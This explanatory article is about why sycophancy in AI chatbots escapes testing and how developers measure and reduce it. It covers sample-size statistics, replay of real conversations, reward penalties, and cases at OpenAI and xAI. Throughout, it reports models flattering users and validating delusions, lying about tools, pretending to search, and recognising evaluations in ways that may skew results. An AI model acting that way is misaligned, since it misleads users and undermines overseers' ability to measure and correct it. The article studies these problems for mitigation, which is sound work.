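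A larger test only measures users' preferences more precisely. Suppose users choose the more flattering of two versions 52% of the time. After 1,000 choices, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 55%, so the company can't be sure that users prefer it. After 100,000 choices, the interval runs from 51.7% to 52.3%, so the company can be confident that they do, but it knows no more about whether the flattering version misleads them. Meta's model for predicting heart reactions had the same limitation. It forecast reactions very well but was poor at telling true replies from false ones.

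To fix this, developers could keep the A/B test and add a measure that doesn't depend on users' approval. For example, they could randomly sample conversations from each version and count how often the model endorsed a claim that needed correcting. They could also ask users a few weeks later how the advice had turned out, since some of the Claude users described earlier gave poor ratings only after they regretted acting on its advice.

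### Tests that measure something else

Before the April update, OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, but had not made that research part of its release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. A model that praised a well-meaning user's bad business plan could have passed all of these tests.

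OpenAI's published tests are now broader. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. Two are close to sycophancy: encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance, and reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. None of the 20 covers everyday flattery or agreement with ordinary mistakes. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has entries for hallucinations and for simulated conversations about mental health, but no heading for sycophancy in its sections on safety, health and alignment. OpenAI may test for it under another heading or without publishing the results.

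A test can also measure how often a model agrees with users without measuring whether those users are right. Suppose users are right in 70 of 100 conversations. One model agrees with those 70 users and corrects the other 30. Another agrees with 70% of users whether they are right or wrong, so it endorses 21 mistakes and disputes 21 true claims. Both models agree 70% of the time, so a test that counted only agreement would give them the same score.

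Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this by judging the user's claim before judging the answer, but their grader still makes errors. In a second check, on 99 examples it had not seen, its grades differed from the experts' about 7% of the time. Such errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a grader catches 90% of bad answers but also wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If the true rate of inappropriate agreement doubles from 1% to 2%, the measured rate rises only from 2.9% to 3.8%, an increase of less than a third.

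Developers can address both problems with fairly little effort. They can ask each question twice, once as a user who is right and once as a user who is wrong, so that a model can't score well by always agreeing or always disagreeing. People can check a sample of the grader's decisions, including answers it passed, to estimate how often it makes each kind of error.

### Tests that are shorter and less personal than real use

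Many tests send a model a single message with no user history. Real users have histories, and in the Meta study, placing a matching profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Lambert points out that to test memory, developers have to invent users who cover the whole range of normal use, which is almost impossible to do completely. Lambert also thinks developers miss some of what happens in ordinary use, because many of them write clever prompts or use different versions of the model.

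But a developer can find a large effect without complete coverage. It could give the model the same prompts with no profile, with the user's own profile and with a stranger's. Comparing the three sets of answers would show how much agreement comes from having any profile and how much comes from the profile matching the user. The developer could repeat the test after 10, 50 and 200 turns of earlier conversation.

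There is some evidence that more realistic tests help, though it comes from AI agents working on long tasks. OpenAI paused internal use of one such model after incidents with it, then built new tests from the failures. It argued that tests should match the length of real use, and found that improving the model on these tests also made it behave more safely in production. The equivalent for sycophancy would be tests built from long conversations that went wrong.

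### Small groups and small samples

An average can hide serious harm to a few people, such as the susceptible 2% of simulated users in the experiment described earlier. Suppose an update raises the rate of inappropriate agreement from 5% to 55% for 2% of users and changes nothing for the rest. The overall rate rises from 5% to 6%, and testers would need about 8,200 conversations with each version to detect the increase reliably. If they sampled only the affected users, they would need about 15 per version.

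It is hard to know which group to examine. A random sample of 750 conversations would include about 15 from that 2%, but testers would see the problem only if they thought to separate those conversations from the rest. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With 100 groups and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about five would appear to have changed even if none had. A developer could choose a few groups in advance, such as people who show signs of a mental health crisis, and confirm any surprising result on new data.

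Rare behaviour is hard to find even when it affects everyone equally. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a developer needs

number of conversations = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − rate)

which is roughly 3 divided by the rate. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the answer is about 30,000. A developer who runs 1,000 test prompts would miss it nine times out of ten.

Measuring a change takes more data than seeing one example. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from rate p₁ to rate p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

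7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

conversations with each version. The table applies this to a rise of one-fifth from four starting rates.

| Change in rate | Conversations needed per version |
|---|---|
| 10% to 12% | 3,800 |
| 1% to 1.2% | 43,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.12% | 430,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.012% | 4.3 million |

Anthropic's researchers found severe distortion of beliefs in 0.076% of Claude conversations. At that rate, testers would need about 31,000 conversations with each version of the model to detect even a doubling.

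The formula assumes that conversations are independent, but conversations with the same person tend to resemble each other, so a developer who collects ten from each user needs more conversations in total. If the correlation between one user's conversations is 0.1, the requirement nearly doubles, from 3,800 to about 7,300. Tests with fixed prompts usually need a smaller sample, because a developer can give the same prompts to both versions and compare the answers pair by pair.

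Targeting the conversations most likely to show the behaviour can also help. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating. Suppose a classifier marks 1% of conversations as risky, and that 1% contains 80% of the cases of a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations. Grading 10,000 marked conversations would turn up about 80 cases, while grading 10,000 at random would turn up about one. The developer can then multiply the rate among the marked conversations by 1% to estimate how much they contribute to the overall rate. This estimate leaves out the cases the classifier missed, so the developer still needs to grade a random sample of the unmarked conversations.

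### Changes tested one at a time

Each of the main changes in the April update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Such changes may interact, so that one makes the model more sycophantic only when another is present. Separate tests can also miss changes that don't interact, if each has an effect too small to detect.

Suppose a model endorses users' mistakes 1% of the time, and each of three changes multiplies the odds by 1.5. One change alone raises the rate to 1.5%, which takes about 8,000 conversations per version to detect. All three together raise it to 3.3%, which takes only about 620. A test with 1,000 prompts would probably miss the effect of each change but detect their combined effect, so the most important test is the one on the finished model.

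To find out whether two changes interact, a developer has to test all four combinations. Measuring an interaction takes about four times as many conversations in total as measuring a simple difference of the same size. For a 2-percentage-point effect on a model with a 10% rate, that is roughly 31,000 conversations instead of 7,700. A developer who only wants to know whether the finished model is safe to release can skip this test, but one who wants to fix the cause may need it.

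OpenAI did evaluate the combined April update, though, so testing changes separately can't by itself explain why the fault reached users.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were real or part of a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the conversations in each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

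A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about it otherwise. In 27% of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it thought it was being evaluated. The rate was 1.2% in tests for cheating on tasks, zero in coding and mathematics tests, and 0.018% in real conversations. None of these tests measured sycophancy.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI accepts that such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that future Astra models will always know when OpenAI is testing them unless the company changes course, but an increase between two models doesn't show that every test will become recognisable.

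Public evidence shows that a model can recognise a sycophancy test, but not that it behaves differently as a result. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) describes a test for political sycophancy, which the evaluators called "somewhat clumsy", in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly guessed that it was being tested and asked the evaluators to be honest about it. The test doesn't show whether Claude would have agreed more with a real user.

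If recognising a test did make a model less sycophantic, a new version could seem to improve when it hadn't. Suppose a model agrees inappropriately 10% of the time in real use, but only 2% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, its measured rate is 6%. If the next version recognises 90% of them, its measured rate falls to 2.8%, even though its rate in real use is still 10%.

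Researchers could settle the question for a particular model by writing the same mistaken claims in two forms, one as an obvious test and the other as part of an ordinary conversation, and comparing how often the model endorses them. They would need to keep the difficulty and emotional tone the same, because either could also affect agreement.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to make tests more realistic by building them from real conversations. (Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll had also worked on the earlier experiment with simulated users.) Their method has four steps:

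1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, stripped of identifying information.
2. Cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have a language model grade the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and look for new kinds.
4. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

The researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones, so replaying conversations largely solved the problem of models detecting tests.

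Replay also predicted the direction of large changes well. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For disallowed content, such as hate and violence, the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the usual tests in 7. Across all the behaviours tracked, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of large changes.

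The forecasts of exact rates were weaker. For 11 of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, replay's forecast was closer than assuming no change since GPT-5.2, and its average score was no better. Among the 11 behaviours that changed a lot, replay was closer for 8. The researchers made the final GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the data they used to check them.

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

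| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating things it had indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

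Replay almost exactly predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools. For the two behaviours closest to sycophancy, it predicted slight falls, but the real rates rose. Encouragement of emotional reliance became about two and a half times as common. The figures for the other behaviour, which concerns delusional beliefs, are less certain because GPT-5.2's rate comes from about seven cases at most.

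The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real product, such as how the model generated its replies. They say they have since fixed the difference they suspect was the main cause. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. If they are right, a repeat of the study should produce noticeably more accurate forecasts.

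Replay also can't show how users would react to the new model, which could matter for sycophancy. The user's messages are responses to the old model, and the new one writes only a single reply. A more agreeable model might lead users to make bolder claims over the next 20 turns, and replay would not show this. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, which suggests this was a minor problem for the behaviours the researchers tracked. But they didn't test everyday sycophancy, and the GPT-5 models may have been too similar for users to respond to them very differently.

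Sample size also limits what replay can find. Using about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, the researchers expected to detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least once in 35,000 replies. Their calculation assumes that the search always finds something that appears ten times, an assumption they could check against only one known example. Everyday sycophancy is far more common than one in 35,000 replies, so the harder task would be to build a grader that can distinguish warranted agreement from sycophancy.

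Outsiders can try a weaker version of the method. OpenAI notes that independent researchers usually can't see private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent data. Using them, the researchers could correctly pick which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside group could therefore run a useful sycophancy test with public conversations, but its forecasts would probably be imprecise.

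### Forecasting rare failures

Even a very large replay would miss a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from a much smaller test. They applied the method to behaviours other than sycophancy, although several of them, including Meg Tong, Mrinank Sharma and Ethan Perez, had worked on the early sycophancy tests.

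A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a prompt that produces a safe answer today may still have a 1% chance of producing a harmful one. By estimating this probability for each prompt, researchers can learn from a test that produced no harmful answers. They then look at how the probability rises among the most dangerous prompts.

In many cases, −ln(p) shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold, where p is the probability that the worst prompt in a typical group of n produces a harmful answer. For example, if p is 0.01% for groups of 100 prompts and 0.1% for groups of 1,000, −ln(p) falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor again gives a forecast for larger groups.

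| Number of prompts | Chance of harm from the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.1% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten most dangerous prompts in their test set. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000 attempts to obtain instructions for making dangerous substances, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes and models, 72% were that close. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Their method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down.

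A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision. The researchers also checked the forecasts against more prompts written by a language model, not against real use. They assumed that later prompts would be of the same kind as the test prompts, but real users may change how they use a new model.

A developer could use the method to estimate how likely the worst of a million conversations is to end with the model confirming a delusion. It would not suit everyday sycophancy, such as flattery, where the overall rate matters more than the worst case and an ordinary sample can measure that rate directly.

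### Simulated users and staged releases

Developers can also have one model play a user and hold a long conversation with another. OpenAI's tests for GPT-6 Astra include mental health conversations with simulated users designed to be difficult. Such tests can follow a conversation as it escalates, which replaying a single reply can't do. But there appears to be no published comparison of their results with real use, so nobody outside the companies can say how well the tests predict real behavior.

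Researchers could at least check whether simulated users seem real. Williams and colleagues ran a similar check on simulated software tools. When the new model called a tool during a replayed coding task, another model simulated the tool's response. A judge then saw one real continuation of the task and one simulated one, and tried to pick the real one. When the simulating model had little background information, the judge picked the wrong continuation 11.6% of the time. When it had access to the original conversation, the code and similar past responses, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. The same test on simulated users would show whether a judge could tell them from people, but not whether they react to flattery as people do.

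A staged release avoids simulation by giving the new model to a small share of users first. Suppose a product has a million conversations a day and 1% of users receive the new version. After one day, the developer has 10,000 conversations, enough to detect a rise in inappropriate agreement from 10% to 12%. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, it would take three days to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An effect that builds up over months of use would not appear in that time, and the first users would be exposed to any harm.

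The choice of test users also matters. After the April update, OpenAI planned to use volunteers. They could spot an odd personality quickly, but they are probably more experienced than most users and less likely to be isolated or in crisis. A random sample would give a better estimate of the average effect.

The developer also needs to run both versions at the same time. In the GPT-5 data, misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may have caused some of the weekly variation. Comparing the new model's results from this week with the old model's results from last month could therefore produce a false alarm or hide a real increase.

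OpenAI hasn't published figures showing how well its staged releases predicted sycophancy. The small A/B test before the April update was a kind of staged release, so a gradual rollout protects people only if the developer measures the right thing.

### When the warning signs were already there

Some of these explanations make developers seem less responsible than they are. Before the April release, expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers had published sycophancy tests in 2022. If the update raised inappropriate agreement from, say, 20% to 50%, about 40 prompts per version would have been enough to reveal it. OpenAI has not published the real increase, but users noticed the change almost at once. For a fault this obvious, the main failures were that nobody ran an existing kind of test and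 OpenAI gave too little weight to its testers' doubts.

Lambert is more sympathetic, estimating that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and nearly all the measured ones looked good. Researchers learn to trust measurements over gut feelings, and a vague feeling that something is wrong is weak evidence. If one candidate model in ten has a serious personality problem, and testers express doubts about 80% of the bad models and 30% of the good ones, a model they doubt still has only a 23% chance of being bad.

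A 23% chance that a model is bad is more than enough reason to run another test. If a sycophancy test catches 90% of bad models and wrongly fails 5% of good ones, a failed test would raise that probability to 84%. OpenAI described its decision as a choice between launching the model and holding it back based only on the testers' opinions. It could also have delayed the launch briefly to find out what concerned them.

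The late-March version of GPT-4o is a better example of failed detection. It was also sycophantic, yet OpenAI restored it after withdrawing the April update. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If each of five updates raised inappropriate agreement by 2 percentage points, from 10% to 20% in total, a 1,000-prompt test comparing each version with the one before would have at most a 30% chance of detecting any given increase. Detecting the full rise by comparing the last version with the original would take only about 200 prompts. Developers can therefore catch slow growth more easily if they keep an old model and compare each new version with it.

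## What reduces the effect, and what does it cost?

Developers can make a model much less sycophantic by training against the habit. In early tests on ChatGPT users, OpenAI found about 70% less sycophancy with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o. Some users then complained that the new model was cold, and within months OpenAI was offering friendlier personalities. Other remedies change the ratings or reward used in training, or what the model reads before it answers. Most of them depend on telling whether the user is right, which is often hard.

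### Changing the ratings

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy might fall if developers relied less on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts. But although independent raters can often judge whether an answer is true, they are usually worse than the prompt writer at judging whether it solved the problem.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting broader panels of raters. Results from the Community Alignment dataset, whose annotators came from five countries, are encouraging, but it differed from the other datasets in too many ways to attribute those results to the broader panel.

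They also suggest checking how often raters reward agreement with each kind of claim, then rebalancing the data before training. In the invented dataset from earlier, the agreeing answer wins 58% of the time because users are usually right. If the developer gives true and false claims equal weight, that falls to 50%. A reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones then won't learn to favour agreement, which unfortunately includes agreement with users who are right.

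Rebalancing can also make the problem worse. Chatbot Arena's voters preferred agreement more strongly on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones, so giving those moral claims more weight would strengthen the reward for misplaced agreement. In HH-RLHF, where the pattern was reversed, the same change would weaken that reward. Developers therefore have to measure the preference in each group of examples before deciding which to weight more heavily.

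Raters favoured agreeable answers more when the user seemed closed to disagreement, so a dataset with many stubborn users could reward agreement even if half of them were wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose balancing data for the user's openness to disagreement and the subject, as well as for whether the user is right, but they have not trained a model on rebalanced data.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

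A developer who can't fix the ratings can correct the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest correction that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. For a prompt in which the user is wrong, they divide the starting model's possible answers into those that agree and those that don't, called corrections here. They then define two averages:

m₁ = average of e^(β × reward) among the agreeing answers

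m₀ = average of e^(β × reward) among the corrections

Each answer counts in proportion to how often the starting model gives it. Applying the formula for ideal training to each group then gives

new odds of agreeing = starting odds × m₁ / m₀

Agreement grows whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. Now subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward of every agreeing answer. This multiplies m₁ by e^(−βλ) and leaves m₀ alone. To keep the odds where they started, m₁ × e^(−βλ) has to equal m₀, so

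λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training won't increase agreement on that prompt and the penalty is zero.

The change is "smallest" in the sense that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, this one has the lowest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would have produced. That divergence depends on how far the total share of agreeing answers moves and how much the mix of answers changes within the agreeing and non-agreeing groups. The penalty lowers the total share only to the starting rate, and because it is the same for every agreeing answer, it doesn't change the mix within either group. A clear correction therefore keeps its full advantage over a muddled one, and the model keeps most of what it learned from approval.

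If every agreeing answer scores 0.10 higher than every correction, the right penalty is 0.10. When scores vary, the right penalty depends on how strongly training optimises for the score. In the earlier example with mild and gushing flattery, agreeing answers scored 0.09 lower than corrections on average, so a developer who checked only the average would see no need for a penalty. The formula gives a penalty of 0.30 at a beta of 1 and 0.39 at a beta of 10, because stronger training drops the gushing answers and favours the mild ones. A penalty that worked in a short training run may therefore be too small for a longer one.

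Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, and the results might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a single penalty for all prompts with false claims, which keeps the average rate of agreement from rising. Agreement can still rise on some of those prompts. Suppose again that agreement scores 0.10 higher on 35% of prompts and 0.10 lower on the rest, with a starting rate of 20% and a beta of 40. A single penalty of about 0.058 keeps the average at 20%, but the model now agrees 57% of the time on the prompts where agreement scores higher and almost never on the others.

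### The need for a reliable detector

The penalty works only if the developer can detect agreement during training. Shapira and colleagues list three options: a language model that judges each answer, a small model trained for the task, or a probe that detects signs of agreement in the model's internal activity. They warn that all three will make mistakes, because people often imply their views and a neutral answer can look much like a soft endorsement. Training may then reinforce agreement that the detector misses.

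A penalty can lose much of its benefit if the detector misses even a small share of agreeing answers. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.10 higher and the penalty exactly cancels this advantage, but the detector always misses the subtlest tenth of agreeing answers. At a beta of 10, agreement rises only from 20% to 23%. At a beta of 40, it rises to 61%, because training shifts the model towards the answers that escape the penalty. Agreement would reach 93% at that beta without a penalty, so the imperfect detector still helps, but the remaining sycophancy is harder to spot.

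The developer also has to know when a user is wrong. A detector that recognises agreement but not errors would penalise the model for agreeing with a user who correctly says that Paris is the capital of France.

There is some evidence that penalizing agreement reduces sycophancy. According to Shapira and colleagues, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) showed this in best-of-N sampling by subtracting a signal of agreement from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derived the size of the penalty mathematically but did not train a model with it. They leave open whether the smallest penalty preserves more of a model's helpfulness than a cruder one, which would be the main practical reason to prefer it.

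The penalty is also designed only to hold sycophancy at its starting level. In the three open models that Yang and colleagues followed through training, most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Removing that sycophancy would require a larger penalty or a remedy applied earlier in training.

### Training GPT-5 to be less sycophantic

OpenAI tried to make GPT-4o less flattering by changing its system prompt. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that such changes are easy to make but have less effect than post-training. For GPT-5, OpenAI took conversations that resembled real use, scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training.

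On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast version, a 64% drop, and to 0.040 for its reasoning version. In early A/B tests, OpenAI checked a random sample of responses and found sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paying ones. In this case, a test on fixed prompts predicted a large change in real use fairly well.

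How much of the drop came from the new reward is less certain. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and OpenAI did not publish results for a version trained without that reward. OpenAI also does not say whether the same grader supplied the reward and measured the outcome. If it did, GPT-5 may have partly learned what that grader rewards.

Outside tests support the claim that GPT-5 was safer, though they measured something slightly different. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI told the newspaper it had since improved its safeguards for long conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65 to 80%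 fewer responses that fell short of its standards for conversations with people in distress.

### When xAI's Grok became more popular and more sycophantic

A developer can train a model against sycophancy and still end up with a more sycophantic one. In November 2025, xAI released Grok 4.1, a chatbot model it had trained to improve style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, using other AI models as judges. According to the launch announcement, *Grok 4.1* (2025), xAI first gave preliminary versions to a growing share of users for two weeks. In blind comparisons, the new model won against the existing one 64.78% of the time.

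xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives results for a standard sycophancy test, in which a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. Grok 4 was sycophantic 7% of the time. The rate for Grok 4.1 was 19% when it reasoned before answering and 23% when it didn't. Training and the other changes between versions had multiplied the odds by about 3 and 4, which is as much as any habit grew in the training experiments described earlier.

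xAI also states in the model card that training Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic reduced its sycophancy. That could be true if the model would otherwise have scored even higher, but xAI did not publish a score for a version without this training. Any reduction was too small to offset the increase from the rest of the update.

This is the clearest public case of users' preference and measured sycophancy rising together in a commercial model, but it is only a correlation because xAI changed several things at once. Some of the preference may also have been deserved. The announcement reports fewer factual errors in answers to people seeking information, and its main example of the new personality is a kinder reply to someone grieving for a cat.

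xAI's next attempt went better. For Grok 4.20, released in 2026, a language model judged how severe any undesirable behaviour was, and training reduced the reward accordingly. This resembles the penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose, although xAI does not describe using their formula to set its size. The table combines results from the Grok 4.1 card and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Ranges cover different versions of the same model.

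| Behaviour | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to a wrong suggestion | 7% | 19–23% | 3–4% |
| Validating a user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Answering differently when the user states the opposite belief | 36% | Not reported | 35–38% |

xAI credits its training against sycophancy for the drop in validated delusions. But the last row hardly changed. For that test, the company took real questions, such as one about UFO sightings, and added a belief that aliens were real or a belief that they weren't. It then counted how often the model's two answers differed substantially.

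One explanation is that the training taught Grok to resist wrong answers to factual questions without making it more consistent on matters of opinion. But giving two users different answers isn't always sycophantic, because someone who is sure that aliens have landed may need to hear different evidence from someone who is sure that they don't exist. To tell how much of the 35% is a problem, xAI would have to check whether each answer was reasonable for that user.

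### Limiting profiles and memory

After release, a company can still change what user information it gives the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that products could summarise profiles differently or leave them out when a task requires factual correction. They add that past conversations need similar safeguards.

The benefit of removing profiles would vary by model, and would be much larger for GPT-4o Mini than for Claude 4.6 Opus, which profiles barely affected. Restricting profiles only when the stakes are high would leave much of the problem in place, because the average increase was nearly the same for medium-stakes claims (6.94 points) as for high-stakes ones (6.99 points).

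Leaving out a profile can also do harm. A model that doesn't know about a user's allergy or medication may give worse advice, and correction matters most on questions like these. A company could instead have the model judge the user's claim without the profile, then use the profile to fit the advice to the person. This would take more computing, and nobody appears to have published a test of it. Rewording the instruction to personalise answers would take less computing.

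### What a correction can cost

Dropping approval signals would remove one source of sycophancy, but also useful information. People often like an answer because it is clear, relevant or considerate, and no automatic grader captures all of that. When two answers are equally correct, users' ratings may be the only sign that one made sense to the person who asked. Crowdworkers in Anthropic's data rewarded truthfulness as well as agreement. A targeted penalty is therefore more attractive than discarding the ratings, provided the sycophancy detector is good enough.

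A poorly targeted penalty produces needless disagreement. Because users are usually right, even a small general bias against agreement can do more harm than good. Suppose users are right in 80 of every 100 conversations, and a model agrees with 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If training cuts the odds of agreeing to a quarter of what they were, whether or not the user is right, the model will agree with 83% of true claims and 10% of false ones. In every 100 conversations, it will endorse about four fewer mistakes but also fail to confirm about ten more true claims.

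This change would look like an improvement on most sycophancy scores. In the Meta study, for instance, strongly challenging a valid claim counts as inappropriate pushback but doesn't raise the rate of inappropriate agreement. The sycophancy results for GPT-5 include no measure of needless disagreement. A developer could report both kinds of error together, so that a model couldn't get a good result by disputing everything.

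Most complaints about GPT-5 were about its tone. Users told OpenAI that the model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. These complaints don't show that GPT-5 disagreed with people who were right, but the colder tone was a problem for a company that depends on people coming back. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

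By the middle of that month, Altman had announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Customers could soon choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". Demand for a pleasant assistant has persisted. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, Altman wrote that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and would prioritise it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

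### Letting users choose a warm assistant

OpenAI's staff argued about this kind of choice before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 an app called Replika used the company's technology to let people create AI friends, and many users fell in love with them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some employees thought adults should be free to do as they wanted, while others, including the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger, thought the arrangement was too risky. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

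The argument for letting users choose is strongest for tone. A grieving person may want comfort, while someone checking a contract may want blunt criticism, and a single personality will suit one of them badly. A friendly assistant can still point out a mistake. Choice also lets a company keep a more candid default, instead of making everyone's assistant warmer to satisfy the people who ask for warmth.

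The argument against letting users choose a personality is that the choice may change more than the tone. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained were less accurate, and because people often mistake agreement for objectivity, someone who picks a friendly personality may not realise that its answers are worse. Validation could also do the most harm to the people most drawn to it. In a study by OpenAI and MIT, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this doesn't show that the chatbot caused them.

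The number of people at risk is large, even if the share is small. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% of users, equivalent to about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Mental health professionals told a newspaper that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

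If a company rewards a "friendly" personality for validating users, the habit of agreeing with users could spread to its other personalities and affect people who didn't choose the friendly one. Mentions of goblins spread this way from OpenAI's "Nerdy" personality.

On this evidence, letting users choose a tone is reasonable if the facts and the necessary criticism stay the same. Companies can check this by giving every personality the same mistaken claims and comparing how often each one corrects them. If the friendly version corrects fewer mistakes, the company should fix that version or at least tell users about the problem before they select it.

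### The latest scores

The newest published scores can look almost perfect. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports that the model gave in to a user's wrong answer only 0.04% of the time, compared with 0.01% for Grok 4.5. Both rates are so low that the test can barely measure further improvement. The company now uses a different internal test from the one in the Grok 4.1 card, so the drop from around 20% to 0.04% isn't a reliable measure of improvement. Grok 4.20's mixed results also show how much the scores depend on the test.

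OpenAI's recent system cards give more space to mental health than to everyday sycophancy. The GPT-5 card had a separate section on sycophancy, but the GPT-6 Astra card's contents list has no such heading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists three health tests, two of them about mental health.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study allows a fairer comparison between companies because it gave the same mistaken or doubtful claims to 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The group included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none of the companies' newest models. When the models had no personal information, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. This wide range means that training an assistant doesn't inevitably make it agree with mistakes often. The study's main score doesn't show whether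 the models with the lowest rates also challenged more users who were right.
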